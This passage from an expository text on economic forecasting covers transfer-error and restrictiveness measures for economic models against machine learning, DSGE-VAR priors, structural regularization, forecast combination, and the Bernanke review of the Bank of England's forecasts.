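A third measure, transfer deterioration, divides a model's error in a new domain by the error it would have after being refitted there. Suppose a model has an error of 12 in a new domain, refitting it there would cut this to 10, and the best method fitted there has an error of 8. The transfer deterioration is 12/10, or 1.2, while the normalised transfer error is 12/8, or 1.5. A high deterioration means that collecting data in the new domain would be worthwhile.

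They applied these measures to choices about risk. Participants in many separate experiments had stated the guaranteed payment they would value as much as a lottery with two possible prizes. The economic models were expected utility, in which people weight the usefulness of each prize by its probability, and cumulative prospect theory, in which they also misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. They compared these with two machine-learning methods, a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts by averaging the outcomes of similar cases.

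When the old and new data came from the same group of people, the machine-learning methods were slightly more accurate for most groups. The economic models were more reliable when predicting across groups. The middle 90% of normalised transfer errors ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest could transfer as well as prospect theory, but its largest errors were much larger.

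The machine-learning methods did worse mainly when the lotteries changed. When Andrews and colleagues compared only groups of people who had seen the same lotteries, all the methods transferred about equally well. This suggests that the machine-learning methods did not do worse because they had learned the quirks of particular groups.

It is easy to see how this can happen. Suppose people value an even chance of winning 100 at about 40. A simple expected-utility model for a lottery that pays $z$ with probability $p$ is

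$$\text{value} = (p\,z^{\alpha})^{1/\alpha}$$

and fitting it to this answer gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.76. For an even chance of winning 1,000, the same model predicts a value of about 400. A random forest predicts by averaging answers it has already seen. If none of them was above 100, it can't predict 400. The quadratic curve in Mao and Xu's simulation failed for a similar reason when prices moved outside the sample.

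The model's advantage depends on its formula staying roughly right for larger prizes. The method also assumes that the new domain is drawn from the same population of domains as the old ones. Another lottery experiment fits that assumption better than an unprecedented policy does. Andrews and colleagues offer a version of the method that relaxes the assumption somewhat.

Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, reports a similar result from a setting closer to policy. Gechter and co-authors found that structural models gave better recommendations about school subsidies in new places than machine learning did. Liang thinks more studies are needed to know how general this result is.

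### How much a theory rules out

Prospect theory's good predictions could mean that it describes how people think about risk, or only that it is flexible enough to fit most answers they might give. Measuring a model's restrictiveness helps distinguish these explanations. The simplest measure, which the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991, depends on the share of conceivable data patterns that the model cannot reproduce. It treats patterns the model almost reproduces the same as those it misses by a lot, and working out which patterns a model can reproduce exactly is often difficult.

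Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, proposed a measure that a computer can calculate for almost any model. The researcher generates many random patterns of behaviour $g$ that obey only basic rules, such as people preferring more money to less. The model then gets as close to each as it can:

$$\text{restrictiveness} = \frac{\text{average error of the model's best fit to } g}{\text{average error of a simple baseline's best fit to } g}$$

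The baseline might predict the same value for everything. A model scores 0 if it can fit anything and 1 if it fits random patterns no better than the baseline. McDonald and Shalizi ran a rough test of the same kind on a DSGE model by relabelling its data series, since a restrictive model should fit badly when wage data are used in place of output data.

A popular version of prospect theory scores only 0.28 for restrictiveness on lotteries with two prizes, so its good fit to real answers is weak evidence that its structure is right. This version is more restrictive for lotteries with more prizes, so a good fit there would be stronger evidence.

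A restrictive model can also be restrictive in the wrong way, so Liang pairs this score with "completeness", which measures how much of the predictable behaviour a model captures:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{baseline error} - \text{model error}}{\text{baseline error} - \text{lowest achievable error}}$$

If a baseline has an error of 100, the best possible predictor has an error of 40 and the model has an error of 55, the model is 75% complete. Researchers often estimate the best possible predictor's error with a machine-learning method. Adding a free parameter generally raises completeness and lowers restrictiveness, so researchers can ask whether the better fit justifies the added flexibility. The three switches that Wiese and colleagues considered for their simulated firms would be natural candidates for this test.

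According to Liang's survey, economic models are nearly complete in some laboratory tasks, including valuing simple lotteries and predicting how often people cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They fall far short of machine learning in others, such as valuing lotteries with unknown probabilities. In one repeated game, a leading model of how players learn was only about 30% complete. Nobody has yet found a rule that predicts which tasks will suit the economic models.

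Even a nearly complete model may score well because of the cases that researchers happened to choose. Liang describes work with Fudenberg on a simple theory of games, in which each player assumes that the opponent picks moves at random. The theory predicted play in existing experiments very well. Liang and Fudenberg then trained an algorithm to find games where the theory would fail, and recruited people to play them. The theory predicted play badly in these new games, although people's choices followed consistent patterns that another model explained better.

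## Combining economic theory with statistical models and judgement

A false theory can still contain useful information, so a forecaster can give it some weight without trusting it fully. One way is to move a statistical model's coefficients part of the way towards the values the theory implies. Another is to average the forecasts of several models. Central banks also combine models, and their staff then use judgement to adjust the result.

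### Adding artificial data to real data

A Bayesian VAR usually pulls its coefficients towards the no-change rule, which has no economic content. In *Priors from General Equilibrium Models for VARs*, Del Negro and Schorfheide (2003) proposed pulling them towards a DSGE model instead. Their method, the DSGE-VAR, works as if the economist simulated data from the DSGE model, added them to the real data and fitted a VAR to both. The weight on the theory is $\lambda$, the number of artificial observations divided by the number of real ones. When $\lambda = 0$ the result is an ordinary VAR, and as $\lambda$ grows the VAR approaches the DSGE model.

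Suppose a forecaster needs only one coefficient. The theory says it is 0.5, a regression on the real data says 0.9, and the explanatory variable has the same variance in the artificial and real data. The combined estimate is

$$\hat{b} = \frac{0.9 + 0.5\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is 0.7, and with $\lambda = 3$ it is 0.6.

The best $\lambda$ depends on how wrong the theory is and how imprecise the data are. If the estimate from real data has a standard error of $s$ and the theory's value is wrong by $d$, the expected squared error of the combined estimate is

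$$\frac{s^2 + \lambda^2 d^2}{(1+\lambda)^2}$$

which is smallest when $\lambda = s^2/d^2$. If $s$ and $d$ are both 0.2, the best $\lambda$ is 1 and the combined estimate typically misses by 0.14. But if the theory is wrong by 0.4, using $\lambda = 1$ gives a typical miss of 0.22, which is worse than ignoring the theory.

Since $s^2$ shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of real observations, the best $\lambda$ shrinks too, but the best number of artificial observations stays the same. A false theory is therefore worth the same amount of data however large the real sample is.

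### How much weight the theory gets in practice

Del Negro and Schorfheide tried the method with a small DSGE model of output, inflation and the interest rate. They made forecasts from 90 dates between 1975 and 1997, each time using the latest 80 quarters. Before each forecast they chose the $\lambda$ with the highest marginal likelihood, so they did not need to know the outcomes they were forecasting. The chosen $\lambda$ was usually about 0.6, or 48 artificial quarters, which gives the theory a weight of 37.5% in the one-coefficient formula.

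The table shows how much smaller the DSGE-VAR's RMSE was than those of an ordinary VAR and a Bayesian VAR. A negative figure means the DSGE-VAR's RMSE was larger.

| | Ordinary VAR, 1 quarter | Ordinary VAR, 4 years | Bayesian VAR, 1 quarter | Bayesian VAR, 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 17.3% | 19.1% | 1.1% | 21.6% |
| Inflation | 8.4% | 13.2% | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| Interest rate | 7.3% | 5.8% | −7.6% | 2.4% |

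The ordinary VAR was easy to beat because it had 13 coefficients per equation and only 80 quarters of data. The gains over the Bayesian VAR were small at short horizons. The four-year gains were larger, but the 90 overlapping forecasts cover only about six separate four-year periods, and Del Negro and Schorfheide did not report significance tests.

Forecasts were most accurate at moderate values of $\lambda$. Accuracy changed little between 0.5 and 5, then fell sharply as $\lambda$ rose further and the VAR approached the pure theory. Longer-range forecasts did best with a somewhat larger $\lambda$, because errors in the coefficients compound over time.

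*On the Fit of New-Keynesian Models* (Del Negro, Schorfheide and colleagues, 2006) applied the method to a larger DSGE model, a variant of Smets-Wouters with seven series. With 30 years of data, the preferred $\lambda$ was between 0.75 and 1.25. By the one-coefficient reasoning, the theory's coefficients were about as inaccurate as coefficients estimated from 30 years of data, so the theory was informative. But it was also false, because the preferred $\lambda$ should have been much larger if the model were true. Sungbae An and Schorfheide confirmed this expectation by simulating data from a small DSGE model and finding that the fit kept improving as $\lambda$ rose.

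One quarter ahead, the DSGE model and an ordinary VAR were about equally accurate overall, and the DSGE-VAR was clearly better than either. It would also have been hard to choose between the DSGE model and a loosely restricted VAR, because data from 1974 to 2004 favoured the DSGE model by about 150 to 1, while data from 1970 to 2000 overwhelmingly favoured the VAR. The preferred $\lambda$ was much the same in both periods.

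The DSGE-VAR still had one of the theory's faults. The theory assumes that output, consumption, investment and real wages all grow at the same rate in the long run, but in the data they did not. The researchers built this assumption into the VAR as well, so the data could not override it at any value of $\lambda$, and this made the forecasts less accurate.

A change in the preferred $\lambda$ can also show which mechanisms are useful. When Del Negro and colleagues removed habit persistence from the model, the preferred $\lambda$ fell and the fit became much worse. Removing the rule that links some prices and wages to past inflation made far less difference. These results give some support to the suspicion that the HANK model forecast consumption badly because it lacked habit persistence.

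Marcellino and Rychalovska (2014), in *Forecasting with a DSGE Model of a Small Open Economy within the Monetary Union*, report that restrictions from a DSGE model also improved a VAR's forecasts of wages and unemployment in Luxembourg.

#### Using a DSGE-VAR to predict a new policy

Unlike an ordinary VAR, a DSGE-VAR has a policy rule that can be changed. Del Negro and Schorfheide used data up to mid-1979 to predict how much inflation would vary if the Federal Reserve responded more strongly to it, raising its rate by 1.8 points instead of 1.1 for each extra point of inflation. The predictions for the stronger response were centred close to the variability of inflation after 1982, but the method did not predict that output would also become more stable. This wasn't a true forecast, because the figure of 1.8 came from studies of the later period.

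The method changes the policy rule only in the artificial data, while the real data still come from the old policy. Suppose that in the one-coefficient example a new policy lowers the true coefficient by 0.2, and the theory correctly predicts this fall, from 0.5 to 0.3 in its own value. With $\lambda = 1$, the combined estimate falls only from 0.7 to 0.6, half the true change. The $\lambda$ that forecasts best can therefore make a DSGE-VAR understate the effect of a policy. Del Negro and Schorfheide acknowledge that only an infinite $\lambda$ fully answers the Lucas critique.

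### Hybrids for conditions outside the data

Mao and Zheng (2020), in *Structural Regularization*, designed a method for predicting under new conditions. The economist first estimates a structural model and then fits a flexible statistical model $g$, with a penalty for departing from the structural one. In outline, the method chooses $g$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - g(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \times \big(\text{distance between } g \text{ and the structural model}\big)$$

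Suppose a shop has charged between 8 and 12 for a product and wants to predict its sales at 20. The shop has plenty of data for prices between 8 and 12, which keep the curve close to actual sales in that range. It has no data at 20, so the penalty matters more there and keeps the curve close to what the theory predicts. The DSGE-VAR works on a similar principle, but in this method the statistical model can be a neural network or a random forest.

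Mao and Zheng tested the hybrid only on simulated data on auctions, firms entering and leaving a market, and consumer demand. In several tests the simulated people made mistakes or had wrong expectations, while the structural model assumed they were perfectly rational. The hybrid still predicted behaviour under new conditions much more accurately than purely statistical models did. Mao and Zheng do not claim that it beats a good statistical model under familiar conditions.

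An ensemble instead estimates the structural and statistical models separately and combines their predictions. Mao and Xu compared two ways of doing this in a simulation of consumers choosing between goods. Given enough data, their "doubly robust" method gives the right answer if either model is correct. But when they gave the structural model the wrong substitution parameter, neither model was correct. The method then put most of its weight on the statistical model, a fitted curve that was more accurate at the observed prices but badly wrong beyond them.

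A weighted ensemble did better. One version uses fixed weights that minimise the error on data held back from estimation. Another uses a random forest to vary the weights with the conditions. In this example, both came close to the true demand curve, inside and outside the observed range of prices.

These results show that the methods can work when the theory is wrong, but the researchers chose how wrong it was. Real data from prices already observed also can't show which model should get more weight at new prices. A harder test would apply these methods to a real policy change, such as Mexico's school subsidy, using only data from before the change.

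### Why averaging forecasts reduces error

Averaging helps because forecasts often miss in different directions. If one forecaster predicts growth of 3%, another predicts 1% and the outcome is 1.8%, their errors are 1.2 and 0.8 points. The average forecast is 2%, which misses by 0.2 points.

For two unbiased forecasts with typical errors of $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the average has a mean squared error of

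$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{4}$$

If two forecasts each typically miss by 1 point and their errors are independent, their average typically misses by 0.71 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average misses by 0.95. Averaging can be worse than using the more accurate forecast alone if the other is much less accurate. With typical errors of 1 and 1.5 points and the same correlation, the average misses by 1.19.

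Giving better forecasts more weight can reduce the combined error, but the forecaster has to estimate the weights. Suppose the typical errors are 1 and 1.1, again with a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are 73% and 27%, which give a mean squared error of 0.968, compared with 0.993 for equal weights, a gain of 0.025. Estimating one weight from 40 past forecasts adds about 0.024 to the squared error, by the $\sigma^2/T$ rule. The forecaster would therefore need ten years of quarterly forecasts just to match a simple average. Even then, the weights might be out of date, since the relative accuracy of models changes over time.

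*Forecast combinations in a DSGE-VAR lab* (Costantini, Gunter and Kunst, 2014) compares ways of weighting GDP forecasts from four statistical models. It uses artificial data from a DSGE-VAR, in samples of 40 to 200 observations, and then real data. One method, which John Bates and Clive Granger proposed in 1969, makes each weight inversely proportional to the forecast's past mean squared error. In the example above, it would give weights of 55% and 45%, fairly close to a simple average.

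Bates-Granger weights generally did better than equal weights on the simulated data, but equal weights did best on the real data. Costantini and colleagues suggest that equal weights may be the most robust to irregularities in real data. The simulated economy followed the same rules throughout, so past accuracy was a better guide to future accuracy than it usually is.

Coroneo reaches a similar view in a review of earlier research. No single method consistently beats naive forecasts over long periods. Simple averages are hard to improve on, although there is some evidence that Bayesian weights do better for inflation.

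### Forecasting at the Bank of England

Central banks supplement their models with other data and judgement. The New York Fed, for example, adds survey data and staff judgement to its DSGE model. The Bank of England relies even more on judgement. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) reviewed the Bank's methods at its request after the large forecast errors of the early 2020s.

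The Bank's main model is COMPASS, a DSGE model with 18 data series. Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, found that its role had shrunk considerably. It tended to predict that the economy would return to normal, including 2% inflation, too fast, and it had no detailed financial or energy sector. The staff had replaced it with a more detailed model of households, companies and banks for predicting the effects of interest rates. They now used COMPASS mainly to combine the results of other models with people's judgements, and to keep the accounts consistent.

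Each quarterly forecast takes about six weeks. The staff update the previous forecast with new data, short-term forecasts and results from sectoral and statistical models. The nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, then discuss it and add their own judgements. In recent years, for example, they came to believe that inflation was raising wages by more, and for longer, than the models implied, so they raised the forecasts for wages and inflation.

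People can use information that no model contains, such as conversations with businesses or news of a lockdown. Their judgement can also offset a repeated error before anyone knows its cause, as an intercept correction does. But the Bank usually adds new judgements to those from earlier rounds. If the committee raised its inflation forecast by 0.3 points in each of three rounds, 0.9 points of the forecast would come from adjustments. The forecast might be accurate, but the adjustments could hide that the model needed replacing. Bernanke warned of this risk and described the whole system as "complicated and unwieldy".

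#### How accurate the Bank's forecasts were

Coroneo compared the Bank's inflation forecasts with the no-change rule and an autoregression. The table shows the average size of the miss, in percentage points:

| | 2014–18, 1 quarter | 2014–18, 1 year | 2014–18, 3 years | 2019–23, 1 quarter | 2019–23, 1 year | 2019–23, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 2.39 | 3.06 |
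| No-change rule | 0.59 | 1.32 | 2.23 | 1.67 | 3.09 | 3.56 |
| AR | 0.57 | 1.09 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 2.80 | 2.93 |

The Bank's forecasts were more accurate in almost every comparison, although the autoregression was slightly better three years ahead in the later period. The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because each period contains only 20 quarters. In the earlier period, the Bank's lead was significant on every measure of error only for the current quarter and two years ahead. In the later period, whether its lead was significant depended on the measure. On the average size of the errors, the Bank significantly outperformed the no-change rule at every horizon and the autoregression up to a year ahead.

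The comparison doesn't show how much the models or the judgement contributed. The Bank's staff use monthly and survey data to estimate inflation in the current quarter, while the benchmarks use only past quarterly inflation. The Bank's long-range forecasts also stay close to its 2% target, which makes them more accurate when inflation returns to that level. A constant forecast of 2% would be a useful extra benchmark.

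Coroneo also compared the Bank's forecasts with those from a Treasury survey of about 30 professional forecasters, using one forecast a year from 2004 to 2023. Their accuracy did not differ significantly, except that the Bank did better a year ahead on one measure that penalises overprediction more heavily. Averaging the two sets of forecasts would have helped little because they were very similar, perhaps because both relied on judgement and on the interest rates that financial markets expected. Bernanke likewise found that other central banks and British forecasters had become less accurate by about as much as the Bank had.

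#### What Bernanke recommended

Bernanke made 12 recommendations, including replacing or thoroughly revising COMPASS. He said the new system should have detailed models of the financial, housing and energy sectors, and should not assume that people always expect inflation to return to target in the long run. The forecasting contests only partly support adding more detail, since including financial frictions improved forecasts mainly during and after the 2008 crisis.

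Bernanke also wanted the staff to investigate large errors regularly and work out how much of each came from judgement, from outside assumptions such as market interest rates, and from other causes. This would provide the evidence that Coroneo's comparison lacks. The staff already record the judgements in each round, so the Bank could score its forecasts with and without them.

The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 recommendations and promised an update by the end of that year. Hendry and Muellbauer (2024), in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting at the Bank*, welcomed the Bernanke report but thought it left out other failings at the Bank.

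### When a combined forecast has no single explanation

Combining forecasts can make them harder to explain. Suppose low interest rates raise investment in one model and the economy grows by 3%, while in another, indebted households cut their spending and it grows by 1%. The average of 2% may be the best forecast, but it doesn't match what happens in either model. If the forecaster also averages the consumption and investment forecasts using different weights, the parts may no longer add up to the GDP forecast.

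This is a problem for a committee that has to explain its decisions. If a rise in interest rates would lower growth by 1 percentage point in one model and by 0.3 points in the other, the committee could average those effects too. But weights based on past forecast accuracy may be wrong for this purpose, because the model that forecasts better may be worse at predicting what a change in interest rates would do.
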